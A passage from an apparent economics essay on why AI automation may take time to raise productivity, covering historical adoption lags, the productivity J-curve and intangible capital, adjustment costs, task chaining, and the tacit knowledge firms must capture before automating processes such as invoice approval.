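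Operators had the narrow task of hearing a number and connecting two lines. AT&T still had to change a large part of its business before a machine could take over, which suggests that a task's simplicity alone is not enough to judge how soon AI will do it.

### Whether the lags have become shorter

Steam spread even more slowly than electricity. Thomas Newcomen built an early steam engine in 1712, yet in 1870 two-thirds of Britain's steam power was still in coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacturing, according to figures that Ristuccia and Solomou cite. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that the lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

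This is good evidence that new technologies now reach countries sooner, but weaker evidence about how quickly firms reorganize. Comin and Hobijn estimate when a technology arrives in a country, and a country may have its first computers decades before most of its firms use them well. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poorer countries had been catching up with richer ones in how early they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. The sample may also overrepresent recent technologies that spread quickly, since slower ones may not yet be widespread enough to include.

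Davidson counts a task as automatable only once using AI for it would pay. Electric motors did not yet pay in most factories in 1883, and automatic switches did not yet pay in small towns in 1919. Historical lags measured from an invention therefore include many years that a compute-centric model would already include as time spent waiting for better technology. Adding all forty years of electrification to such a model's forecast would count the waiting years twice.

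The lags below are measured between different kinds of events, so averaging them would be misleading. The two shortest, for rebuilding factories and for computers within firms, come closest to how long firms take to reorganize once a technology is affordable.

| Technology | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in American factories | 1883, probable first use of a motor to drive machinery | 1919, start of the productivity surge in David and Wright | 36 |
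| Electricity, with the later date disputed | 1883, as above | About 1909, start of the faster trend in Ristuccia and Solomou | 26 |
| Rebuilding factories for electricity | About 1917, cheaper power from utilities | 1929, motors at 78% of factory drive power | 12 |
| Computers in the American economy | 1971, first commercial microprocessor | 1995, productivity growth accelerates | 24 |
| Computers within large American firms | Firm buys computers | Largest measured gains in Brynjolfsson and Hitt | 5–7 |
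| Mechanized cotton spinning in France | Around 1800, first plant records | Around 1840, weakest mills have gone | About 40 |
| Automatic telephone switching | 1892, first automatic exchange | 1978, AT&T closes its last manual exchange | 86 |

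## How the productivity J-curve arises and how it is measured

When firms reorganize around a new technology, as they did with computers, they build intangible capital that official statistics mostly leave out. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that this omission makes measured productivity growth too low while firms are building the capital and too high once they are using it.

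### Missing output and missing input

Economists calculate total factor productivity as a residual, the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain:

*g*(*A*) = *g*(*Y*) − (*rK*/*Y*) × *g*(*K*) − (*wL*/*Y*) × *g*(*L*)

Here *g*( ) means the yearly growth rate of the quantity in brackets. *A* is measured TFP, *Y* is measured output, *K* is measured capital and *L* is labor. A unit of capital earns *r* and a unit of labor earns *w*, so *rK*/*Y* and *wL*/*Y* are the shares of output that go to capital and labor. Suppose capital grows by 2 percent and receives 40 percent of output, while labor grows by 1 percent and receives 60 percent. Together they account for 1.4 percentage points of output growth. If output grows by 3 percent, measured TFP grows by the remaining 1.6 percent.

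Firms also produce intangible capital that nobody counts. Their total output is then

*Y* + *φI* = *A*′ × *F*(*K*, *U*, *L*)

*I* is the amount of new intangible capital that firms produce in a year and *φ* is its price, so *φI* is its value. *U* is the stock they have built up. *F* describes how the inputs combine, and *A*′ is true TFP. Intangible capital appears on both sides of the equation because firms produce it and then use it, as when an insurer's staff write rules for sorting claims and then apply them.

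Let *η* be the uncounted share of total output, *φI*/(*Y* + *φI*), and let *r*ᵤ be the yearly return on a unit of intangible capital. The error in measured productivity growth is

*g*(*A*) − *g*(*A*′) = *η* × [*g*(*A*) − *g*(*I*)] + (1 − *η*) × (*r*ᵤ*U*/*Y*) × *g*(*U*)

If the result is negative, official figures understate growth. The *η* term is the error from missing output. It is negative when intangible investment grows faster than measured productivity, which is likely when firms start to adopt a new technology. The (1 − *η*) term is the error from missing input. It is positive as long as the stock of intangible capital is growing, because the standard formula attributes that capital's output to efficiency.

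In the early years the stock of intangible capital is small, so missing output matters more. Later, investment levels off while the accumulated stock contributes more and more to production, so missing input matters more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the algebra alone does not guarantee this order, but they expect it because firms have to build intangible capital before they can use it.

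### A firm that reorganizes over five years

Suppose a firm produces 100 a year with a fixed number of staff and machines. For five years it moves staff time worth 4 a year from ordinary production to redesigning processes and training people. The intangible capital this creates earns 20 percent a year, starting the year after it is created. For simplicity, this capital does not wear out during the first five years. From year 6 the firm spends only 1 a year on upkeep.

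| Year | Intangible capital at start of year | Spending on intangible capital | Measured output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 96.8 | 100.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 97.6 | 101.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 98.4 | 102.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 99.2 | 103.2 |
| 6 onward | 20 | 1 | 103 | 104 |

Measured labor and capital never change, so measured TFP changes by the same percentage as measured output. It falls by 4 percent in year 1, rises by about 0.8 percent a year until year 5, and jumps by 3.8 percent in year 6. True TFP, the efficiency with which the firm uses all its inputs, does not change. The firm produces more by year 6 because it has more unmeasured capital.

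According to the formula, most of the jump in year 6 comes from the end of the project. The 75 percent drop in spending on intangible capital accounts for about 3.1 percentage points of the error, because staff go back to work that statisticians count. The larger stock of intangible capital accounts for the other 0.8 points. However, the firm could not have ended the project profitably without the assets it had built.

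By the end of year 5, the firm's total measured output is 12 lower than if it had stayed as it was. It then gains 3 a year, so it makes up the loss by the end of year 9, or later if its owners value early income more than late income.

### Inferring hidden assets from share prices

Firms rarely record how much intangible capital they own, so economists often estimate it from what investors will pay for the firm. These estimates are meant to include what Hall (2000) called "e-capital", which consists of computer-based business methods but not the computers themselves.

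Imagine two retailers that each own $100 million of shops and inventory. One also owns $10 million of computers, and investors value it at $120 million more than the other. If investors are right, the computers explain only $10 million of the difference, and the remaining $110 million must be the value of other things it has, such as trained staff and a better system for ordering inventory. Economists make this comparison across many firms at once with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much market value goes with each extra dollar of each type of asset.

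*Intangible Assets* (Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson, 2002) estimated that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about 12 dollars of market value, which implies that a firm has about 11 dollars of intangible capital for every dollar of computers. The market value estimate is imprecise, with the usual margin of error running from about 4 to 20 dollars.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no comparable data on firms' computers and software for their J-curve calculations, so they assumed 10 dollars of market value per dollar of hardware or software, guided by the earlier estimate, and also tried lower values. For research and development, they used more than 260,000 yearly observations of listed American firms between 1962 and 2017. A dollar of research capital was associated with very roughly 2 dollars of market value, and a dollar of ordinary assets with almost exactly 1 dollar.

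To correct national figures they also needed the growth rate of the hidden stock, which nobody measures. They assumed that it grows as fast as measured capital. They also allowed for the fact that statisticians usually calculate capital's share of output as whatever is left after wages, which mixes in some of the return on intangible capital. True productivity growth is then

*g*(*A*′) = (1 − *η*) × *g*(*A*) + *η* × [*g*(*I*) − *g*(*K*)]

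The correction is large only if firms invest a large share of their output in intangible capital and that investment is growing much faster than the capital stock. A country with a very large stock of intangible capital could still have accurate productivity growth figures if it had been adding to that stock at a steady pace for decades.

### Estimates for the United States

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the intangible capital that goes with computer hardware and software, American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level. Most of the difference came from software, which alone raised TFP by 12.4 percent at the start of 2017. Hardware raised it by 3.2 percent at the end of 2016. Software investment had grown faster than other investment for most of the period since the 1990s, whereas hardware investment slowed after the dot-com crash. Adding intangible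 capital tied to research and development lowered TFP by 1.6 percent, because firms had invested in research at a fairly steady rate.

Correcting for intangible capital does not explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 points. With the correction, it fell from 2.20 to 0.71 percent, a drop of 1.49 points. Firms built a lot of uncounted capital in the later period, but they had also done so during the boom.

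All of these figures depend on the assumed 10 dollars. Cummins (2005), in *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital*, found a much lower number for large firms in the 1990s. He replaced share prices with the profits that professional analysts expected 253 companies to make. By this measure, an extra dollar of information technology was associated with 1.72 dollars of company value, with a margin of error that reached down to about 1.07. If the true figure is 1.72, firms have about 70 cents of intangible capital per dollar of computers instead of 9 dollars, and the 15.9 percent would shrink roughly in proportion, to perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

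### Estimates for other countries

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the share-price method to listed firms in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States between 2006 and 2020. They estimated the value of software from the data instead of assuming it. In the United States, they found that official figures understated TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year because of software, and by 1.6 points in 2019 when they also counted research and organization capital. In Germany and Britain, the understatement from software stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period, and in France and Japan the estimates were nearly flat.

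They suggest that European and Japanese firms buy American-developed software and are more reluctant than American firms to spend heavily on changing how they work. If so, American productivity was further ahead than official figures showed.

The software estimates are indirect, however, because the researchers did not know how much software each firm owned. They assumed that software made up the same share of a firm's total assets as it did in the firm's industry. In some cases, they found that a dollar of software or research was associated with less than a dollar of market value. Taken literally, this would mean that the firms had no hidden assets alongside their software or research. The researchers treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries. Their conclusions did not change when they assumed zero hidden assets in these cases instead,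 so the replacement probably did not create the difference between countries.

Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, used Belgian tax records of sales between firms, rather than share prices, to see what each firm bought from software companies, designers, training providers and consultants. They added survey data on research that firms did themselves. The tax records cover nearly all industries from 2002 to 2019 and include very small firms, which have no share price.

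Belgian firms tend to buy intangible assets in bursts. Bijnens and colleagues looked for years in which a firm's spending on intangibles, as a share of its total costs, was at least three times its average in other years. About 97,000 of roughly 200,000 firms had at least one such year. They compared these firms with firms whose own burst came at least seven years later, which reduces the risk of comparing ambitious firms with stagnant ones.

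Official methods understated the investing firms' TFP by about 3 percent over seven years, while measured TFP in general grew by about 1 percent a year. Accountants had recorded most of the spending as purchases used up at once, like electricity or paper. The effect was strongest in small and young firms and in those with little machinery. The authors attribute this to the longer time these firms need to absorb new assets.

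This is better evidence of hidden investment than anything based on share prices, because the researchers can see the invoices. But while they can see the time a firm's own staff spend on research, they cannot see the time staff spend on reorganization. Much of an insurer's work to fit AI into its claims process, for example, would be missing from the data. The study also measures the gap between official and corrected productivity, so it cannot show whether the firms' customers had to wait longer for more or better products.

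### What share prices may be picking up

Cummins describes using the stock market to value intangible capital as a catch-22. Investors can price these assets correctly only if they have good information about them, but economists turn to share prices because good information does not exist. By this method, Yahoo's intangible assets were worth more than 100 billion dollars in 2000 and less than a third of that in 2003. Some of Yahoo's know-how may have lost its value, but investors had also been far too optimistic about internet companies.

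Monopoly profit creates a similar problem. An insurer with few competitors can charge high premiums, so its shares will be worth more than its buildings and computers even if its processes are no better than anyone else's. If such insurers also own more computers, their monopoly profit will appear in the regression as intangible capital that goes with computers. *The Productivity J-Curve* rules this out by assuming perfect competition, which is hard to accept for the largest American technology companies. Monopoly profit may partly explain why the United States stands out in the five-country comparison.

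Success can also lead firms to buy computers. When a company's prospects improve, its share price rises, and it may spend more on technology because it can afford to. Cummins tried to correct for this and for investors' mistakes. In the same data, a dollar of information technology was associated with 3.19 dollars of stock-market value in a plain comparison, but with only 1.97 dollars after Cummins made a simpler adjustment for the cash that technology-heavy companies tend to hold.

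Cummins also found a problem in the work of Hitt and colleagues. In an earlier version, they had added to the regression a direct, survey-based measure of how each firm organized its work. The high value of computers hardly changed, though it should have fallen if it reflected better organization. The survey may capture only a small part of how a firm works, but then it offers little support for the larger estimate either.

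Investors now seem to value AI in much the same way. *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2019) reports that firms using AI had high market values before they had higher revenue or productivity. Tambe and colleagues think investors expected large returns from assets the firms were still building. The same pattern would appear if investors were too optimistic, and data that end before the returns are due cannot show which explanation is right.

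### What would refute it

Defenders of the J-curve can explain away almost any disappointing productivity figure. They can attribute low productivity to continuing investment, and a later rise to that investment paying off. *The Productivity J-Curve* gives an example of how easily hidden investment can account for slow growth. American GDP grew by about half a percentage point less per year in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007. Hidden investment of 2.7 to 4.1 dollars for each dollar that companies spent on AI would have accounted for the whole gap in 2017. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this ratio plausible because the estimate for computers was even higher, but they did not think AI could explain much of the gap in earlier years.

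They also propose that a technology should not count as general-purpose at a time when it does not lead firms to build significant intangible capital. The definition is reasonable, but it means that a new technology without a J-curve would never count against the theory.

A recovery in productivity does not confirm it either. Suppose the firm in the example had wasted its money and created nothing of value. Its measured output would still have fallen to 96 for five years, then risen back to 100 when it gave up and sent the staff back to their old work. A successful investment differs in that output ends up higher than it would have been without the project, at 103 in the example.

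A fair test of the J-curve explanation for AI would need an advance estimate of how much firms are investing in reorganization and when it should pay off. Firms' records of spending on training, consultants and staff time should add up to about that amount. Once the spending levels off, measured productivity should rise above its previous trend, with the largest gains in the firms that spent the most. The explanation would be wrong for AI if the records showed little such spending, or if, several years after the spending leveled off, these firms were doing no better than similar firms that had not reorganized.

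This test cannot yet be applied to American software, because investment in it was still growing faster than other investment when the data ended in 2017. Likewise, weak productivity during an AI investment boom would not show whether the investment would succeed.

Austrian data fit the J-curve poorly. Friesenbichler and Kügler (2025), in *Short and Medium-term Effects of Intangible Capital on Firm Growth*, found that firms that invested in intangible capital had faster productivity growth in the short term, when the J-curve predicts a dip. The medium-term effects were limited and mostly confined to the best-performing firms. Firms that are already doing well may invest more, which could hide an early dip, but the small later gains are harder to explain.

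### Uncounted output and late output

People often merge two claims when they discuss the J-curve. The first is that official statistics miss output that exists. In year 1 of the example, the firm's staff produce 100 and statisticians count 96. If statisticians counted everything, the dip would disappear from the figures, but nothing would change for the firm or its customers. The 15.9 percent figure for the United States estimates this kind of error. It measures how much more Americans had produced than the statistics showed, not how long they had to wait for it.

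The other claim is that a new technology takes time to raise output because firms have to build intangible capital first. Even with perfect measurement, the firm in the example cannot sell 103 to its customers until year 6. Only this kind of delay slows growth, so this is the kind that matters for the deployment lag.

The two can vary independently. If the firm could build all its intangible capital in year 1, it would spend 20 that year, and measured output would fall to 80 before rising to 103 in year 2. Statisticians would still miss 20 of investment in total, but the dip would be five times as deep and the full gain would come four years sooner. A sharp fall in measured productivity could therefore mean that firms are reorganizing quickly.

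Some losses during reorganization produce no asset. If an insurer installs a claims system, lets the queue grow while staff struggle with it and then scraps it, customers have waited longer and the insurer has gained nothing, except perhaps some experience of what to avoid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include adjustment costs in intangible capital because a competitor that wanted the same working system would have to incur them too, but this reasoning applies only if the system eventually works.

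Estimates of hidden capital still help gauge the delay, because they indicate how much firms have to build. If every dollar of AI equipment needs 9 dollars of new processes and training, as the J-curve calculations assume for computers, reorganization will take far more money and staff time than the equipment. If it needs 70 cents, firms could pay for the reorganization much more easily. Neither figure is enough to calculate the delay in years, because the delay also depends on how much of this work a firm can do at once and how much more it costs to do it faster.

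## Why reorganizing a firm faster costs more

A firm that wants to reorganize in half the time usually has to pay more than twice as much per year. Economists call such costs *convex adjustment costs*. If costs were proportional to the pace, an insurer that could redesign one claims process a year for a million dollars could redesign ten in a year for ten million, and would have no reason to spread the work over a decade. Epoch's GATE model includes convex adjustment costs for factories and machines but not for reorganizing work.

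Reorganizing a firm faster costs more partly because managers' time is limited. In 1959 the economist Edith Penrose argued that a firm's existing managers limit how fast it can grow, because newcomers have to learn how the firm works from people who already know. The same limit applies to reorganization. For example, someone who knows how claims move through an office has to decide which of them AI should handle. One such project may take a few hours of that person's week, but five at once would take the time needed to run the office. Consultants hired to help would need to question the same person.

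Studies of growing firms support Penrose. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* followed Japanese multinationals that had entered American industries. In industries where much of the know-how was tacit and unions were strong, firms that expanded quickly in one period grew less in the next. Gander (2010), in *The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited*, found that American data for 2003–2006 also favored a managerial limit. This evidence is indirect because both studies examine growth, and a firm can reorganize without growing.

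Some steps also depend on earlier ones. A claims office, for example, should decide what AI summaries will contain before it trains people to review them. Starting the training early saves time, but the office then has to repeat some of it when the design changes, and the more steps it overlaps, the more work it has to redo.

Meanwhile, the office still has claims to settle. Suppose its staff can settle 100 a day and 90 arrive. The office can move 10% of its staff to the new system without the queue growing. If it moves 20%, the queue grows by 10 claims a day, and if it moves 30%, by 20. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem at American manufacturers that used AI, which had more half-finished goods and lower productivity in the short run.

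### The best length for a transition

Slow change is expensive too, because the firm has to wait for the gain. The best pace balances the two costs.

Suppose a firm reorganizes at a steady pace over *T* years, completing 1/*T* of the change each year. Let the yearly cost be (*c*/2) × (1/*T*)², where *c* measures how hard the firm is to change. The total cost over *T* years is then *c*/(2*T*). Doubling the pace doubles this total, because each year costs four times as much but the change takes half as many years.

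Let *B* be the yearly gain once the reorganization is complete. If the gain builds up steadily, the firm misses half of it on average during the transition, or *BT*/2 in total. The firm therefore wants to minimize

*c*/(2*T*) + *BT*/2

Taking slightly longer lowers the first term at a rate of *c*/(2*T*²) and raises the second at a rate of *B*/2. At the best duration these rates are equal, which gives

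*T* = √(*c*/*B*)

With *c* = 100, the results are:

| Yearly gain *B* | Best duration *T* in years | Cost of change | Gain forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 2 | 25 | 25 |

A larger payoff shortens the transition, but less than proportionally. A gain 25 times as large makes the transition only five times as fast, and the firm would need a gain 100 times as large to finish in one year instead of ten.

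The rule gives a rough way to adjust historical lags for AI. Large American firms took five to seven years to get the full benefit of their computers, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitt. If AI offered such a firm four times the yearly gain and the change was equally hard, the rule would give a lag of about two and a half to three and a half years.

Economists often assume that costs rise with the square of the pace because this keeps the algebra simple. If costs rose with the cube, a fourfold gain would shorten a ten-year transition to 6.3 years instead of five. If they rose with the power of 1.5, it would take about four years. The steady pace is also a simplification. A firm that could vary its pace would reorganize faster at first, while most of the gain was still missing, and then slow down. Its transition would take about 1.4 times as long as in the table, but a larger gain would shorten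 it by the same proportion as it would at a steady pace.

### Where the rule fails

Some steps take a minimum amount of time, however much a firm spends. For example, an insurer may want to test its new process for a full storm season before extending it to larger claims. If the steps that must be done in sequence take at least three years in total, the best duration is three years or √(*c*/*B*), whichever is longer. In the example, raising the gain from 4 to 25 would then shorten the transition from five years to three instead of two, and raising it further wouldn't shorten the transition any more.

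The formula also assumes that managers know what they stand to gain. If they expect only a quarter of the true gain, they will take twice as long as they should, and if they expect no gain, they will never start. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which were told how other firms had reorganized production around AI. The startups that were told this found 44 percent more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others.

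The most successful startups had the largest revenue gains, so a typical one probably gained much less. Startups also have few old processes to dismantle. A large insurer could learn just as much from the same information and still need years to dismantle its own.

The forgone gain equals *BT*/2 only if a half-finished reorganization brings half the benefit. It may well bring none, or leave the firm worse off than before.

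### Practices that pay only together

Two practices are *complementary* if adopting one makes the other more valuable. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied this idea to factories in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990). A machine that can switch quickly between products is worth little in a factory that makes the same product for months, and changing products often is expensive without such a machine. A factory that adopts both can also hold less inventory, because it can make products soon after customers order them.

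The following invented figures show how this could work in a claims office. They give the number of claims the office settles correctly each day.

| | Handlers must repeat every check | Handlers may rely on a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do the checks | 100 | 97 |
| AI does the checks | 95 | 120 |

If the office adds AI but keeps the old rules, handlers repeat the AI's checks and also have to read its summary. If it changes only the rules, handlers rely on hurried summaries by colleagues and make more mistakes. A manager who tested each change separately would therefore reject both. AI checks lower output by 5 under the old rules but raise it by 23 under the new ones.

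Computers often require changes of this kind. *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies* explains that these changes usually affect communication and incentives across a whole organization, or even its suppliers, rather than one worker's job. Uber, for instance, changed how passengers find a driver and had drivers and passengers rate each other.

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested whether computers, workplace organization and skilled labor complement each other in about 300 large American firms. They combined data on computers and output with a mid-1990s survey of teamwork, employees' authority to make decisions, and skills. If these practices are most profitable when combined, firms should tend to adopt them together. Firms with more computers did give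 employees more authority and employ more educated people. Computers were also more strongly associated with higher output in firms that had made these other changes.

The survey recorded each firm's organization only once, so it could not show how firms changed. Good managers may also have bought more computers, hired better-educated people and raised output for separate reasons. Still, the pattern helps explain the slow returns to computers, since a firm can buy machines much faster than it can change who makes decisions or how skilled its staff are.

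Complementarity favors changing everything at once, even though convex costs make fast change expensive. To deal with this conflict, a firm can change one small part completely, as Allianz did with spoiled-food claims, and then move on to the next. It can also prepare all the pieces while the old process keeps running and switch over on a single day. It then gains nothing until the switch, so it forgoes *BT* instead of *BT*/2, and the best duration becomes √(*c*/(2*B*)). With *c* = 100 and *B* = 1, the best duration falls from ten years to about seven, and the combined cost, including the forgone gain, rises from 10 to about 14.

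### Chains of AI steps

With AI, much of the complementarity comes from how often a person has to check the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again, so a step that AI gets right half the time needs two checks on average. AI can also do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last one, which the paper calls an *AI chain*. Each attempt at the chain then needs only one check, but it succeeds only if AI gets every step right.

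In one of their examples, a job has two steps that are easier for AI and two that are harder. A person takes 8 minutes for each easier step and 6 minutes for each harder one. AI gets an easier step right 70 percent of the time, and each attempt takes 6 minutes to check, so using AI for that step alone takes 6/0.7, or about 8.6 minutes on average. The person is slightly faster on the easier steps and much faster on the harder ones, where AI succeeds only 30 percent of the time.

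If easier and harder steps alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps are next to each other, the firm can chain them. Those two steps then take 6/(0.7 × 0.7), or about 12 minutes instead of 16, and the whole job takes about 24. The model fixes the order of the steps, but a real firm might be able to bring the easier ones together, which is another possible benefit of reorganizing.

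A chain can even include steps that a person would do faster than AI. In another example, a person is faster at two of three steps, yet chaining all three takes 15.6 minutes, compared with 35.4 minutes if the firm gives each step to whichever is faster.

Gains can also jump as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with one hard and one easy step. AI becomes worth using on the easy step once it gets that step right 50 percent of the time, and the job then takes 14 minutes. When that rate reaches about 92 percent, the job takes 10.3 minutes, and from this point the firm does better to chain both steps, although AI still gets the hard one right only about 42 percent of the time. As AI improves from there to perfect accuracy, the time falls to 4 minutes. The last 8 percentage points of improvement on the easy step thus come with a saving of 6.3 minutes, compared with 3.7 minutes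 for the previous 42.

Demirer and colleagues call the points where the best arrangement of work changes *reorganization thresholds*, and offer them as an explanation for the productivity J-curve. But firms in their model reorganize instantly and for free when AI reaches a threshold. The model can therefore explain why gains arrive late as AI improves, but not how long firms take to reorganize afterward. In the square-root rule, reaching a threshold makes *B* grow faster as AI improves, but the firm still has to pay for the change.

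Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking the last step reveals any earlier mistake and takes no longer when the chain is long. A claims reviewer who sees only a payout figure could miss that AI had misread the policy. The researchers point out that chaining would still be worthwhile if each added step lengthened the check, as long as the extra checking took less time than handling the step separately.

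Data on how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude fit the theory. AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighboring ones, and it did less in occupations where the steps suited to AI were scattered. Demirer and colleagues used a language model to order each occupation's tasks, but they found similar patterns in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These are correlations, and the usage data come from a 2025 study of models much weaker than today's. In the February 2026 version of Demirer and colleagues' paper, runs of AI steps averaged 1.45 steps, so there were few long chains to study.

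### The steps left to people

Steps that AI does not take over can limit the quality of the whole job. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps in a recipe. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

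In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to AI. In their model, a product's quality is the product of the quality of each task that goes into it. Workers divide a fixed amount of time among the tasks they still do, so when a machine takes over one task, they can do the others better.

Suppose a claims handler does four steps and gets each right 80 percent of the time. All four are right in 41 percent of claims. If AI takes over two steps and is just as accurate, the handler has twice as long for the other two and might get each right 90 percent of the time. The share of fully correct claims would then rise to 52 percent. Even if the AI made no mistakes, the share would reach only 81 percent, because the handler would still make some.

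Automating one task changes what the firm gains from automating the others. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may therefore have to automate several tasks together, even if AI improves smoothly. They also find that workers' income can rise when only some tasks are automated, because better machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In their model, people gain time for the tasks they keep, whereas in Demirer and colleagues' model, firms save time by having AI do consecutive steps without a person in between. In both models, the share of tasks AI can do is a poor guide to how much a firm will gain.

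*Workflows and Automation* adds that doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. A claims handler who reads policies every day may judge difficult claims better, and so may keep reading some policies that AI could read. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then adds little or nothing to output, while automating the rest adds more because the handler no longer needs the practice.

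These results may be consistent with the CES formulas in compute-centric models. Demirer and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, many firms with rigid sequences of steps can together behave like a CES economy. Jumps at individual firms could then average out across the economy if they came at different times, but each firm would still have to reorganize.

People may still do some steps even after a firm has had plenty of time to reorganize. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find that the cost of AI also rises steeply as its accuracy approaches perfection, so a firm may do best to let AI handle most of a task and leave the doubtful cases to people. In their estimates for 420 tasks that involve interpreting images, only about 11 percent of the pay went to work worth automating when each firm paid for its own system, and most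 of the savings came from partial automation. That share rose sharply when many firms split the cost of developing one system. An insurer that buys a shared system may therefore need people for fewer steps than one that develops its own.

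## Knowledge that firms have never written down

Before a firm can redesign a process around AI, someone has to find out how the process works now. The official procedure rarely covers everything. Employees also rely on unrecorded habits and agreements, and on judgment they could not fully explain to a colleague.

### Tacit knowledge, routines and sticky information

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge tacit only if people could not put it into words. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gave the example of cycling. Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they keep their balance, and some ride perfectly well with a wrong idea of how they do it. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they cannot recognize the disease until they have examined patients. An observer can break a skill into parts, which may help with training, but the learner still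 has to discover how to combine them.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter extended this idea to firms in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They use *routine* to mean a regular way of working that usually involves several people. Each person knows one part and how to respond to the others, so the firm retains this knowledge mainly by continuing to do the work. Routines also limit conflict. For example, two departments may work for years under an arrangement that neither would accept in writing.

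In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), Eric von Hippel calls information *sticky* if it is expensive to move to where someone needs it, in a form that person can use. This includes tacit knowledge, but also information that anyone could write down if they knew it mattered. For example, one scientist said in an interview that another laboratory's gravitational-wave detector was hard to copy because its owner might forget to mention that the technician always weighs down the glued parts with a copy of a physics journal.

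Von Hippel cites a study of 26 projects in which firms moved a technology to another country. Passing on and absorbing the know-how accounted for 19 percent of total cost on average, with a range of 2 to 59 percent across projects. If the share varies as widely in AI projects, the average would be a poor guide to any one firm's share.

### One invoice

Suppose a food company receives a bill for $10,600 from the firm that repairs its freezers. The purchase order was for $10,000, and the company's rules require a manager to approve any bill more than 5 percent above the order. The accounts clerk who handles it draws on the following:

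| What the clerk uses | Where it is |
|---|---|
| The order, the supplier's bank details and the 5 percent rule | Accounting database |
| The plant manager's promise to pay $600 extra for a weekend repair | An email to the supplier |
| The fact that the official approver has moved to another job and a deputy now decides | The heads of the clerk and the deputy |
| The fact that this supplier once billed the same repair twice | The clerk's memory, since nothing in the database links the two bills |
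| A sense that a bill looks wrong | The clerk's judgment |

An AI system that could see only the database would send the bill to someone who no longer approves bills. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), a proposal for a company-wide AI system, describes the same problem and claims that most of what makes a firm effective is tacit knowledge, found in chat threads, recorded calls and the way controllers decide what to approve. But only the last row of the table is tacit in Polanyi's sense. The clerk could explain the rest in ten minutes if asked. The difference affects how long automation takes, because a firm can collect unrecorded facts by asking, but judgment usually takes many examples to pass on.

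### Making the process usable by AI

Someone first has to record what the staff actually do. The people who know most are often too busy to help, and they may also lose by helping, because a clerk who explains every exception becomes easier to replace. Under Von Hippel's definition, information becomes stickier when its owner charges for it, and a clerk who keeps quiet has much the same effect. Firms can collect such knowledge in less threatening ways. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an American car plant where workers noted problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to change production in ways that helped everyone in a similar position.

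People will then describe the same process differently. The purchasing department may let good suppliers exceed the order by 10 percent, while the finance department allows only 5. Both departments could carry on this way while the rule was unwritten. Writing a single rule forces a senior manager to choose between them, and the project can stall because the losing department has reason to resist.

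Next, the company has to connect its systems. The order may be in one program, the delivery record in another and the promise of an extra $600 in an email account. NIST, the American standards agency, lists integration with older systems among the common obstacles to AI in manufacturing. Connecting the systems may have to wait for the company's own programmers or its software supplier.

Granting access is a separate problem from making the connection, because the plant manager's emails about freezers are stored alongside emails about salaries and lawsuits. Security staff will take the blame for any leak but gain little from faster invoices, so they have good reason to refuse access.

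The company also has to decide what counts as a correct result before it can test the AI. Past payments are an unreliable guide because some were mistakes that nobody noticed. Departments may also disagree about what is correct. Finance may want every document in order before it pays, while the plant manager may want to pay quickly because no other firm repairs freezers on Sundays.

Finally, the company must decide which bills are exceptions that go to a person, and to whom. Staff will discover some exceptions only when they happen, perhaps at the end of the tax year or after a merger. An exception may also reveal a conflict that the company thought it had settled, and then the team has to go back a few steps.

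Von Hippel and a colleague saw such return trips when they followed 27 failures of machines that assemble circuit boards. Problem-solving moved between the factory and the development laboratory about twice per failure on average, and up to seven times. Engineers could not tell in advance which facts from the factory they would need. Allianz presumably went through some version of all these steps in its hundred days, but it had chosen claims with simple rules and few exceptions.

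### Evidence that digital groundwork comes first

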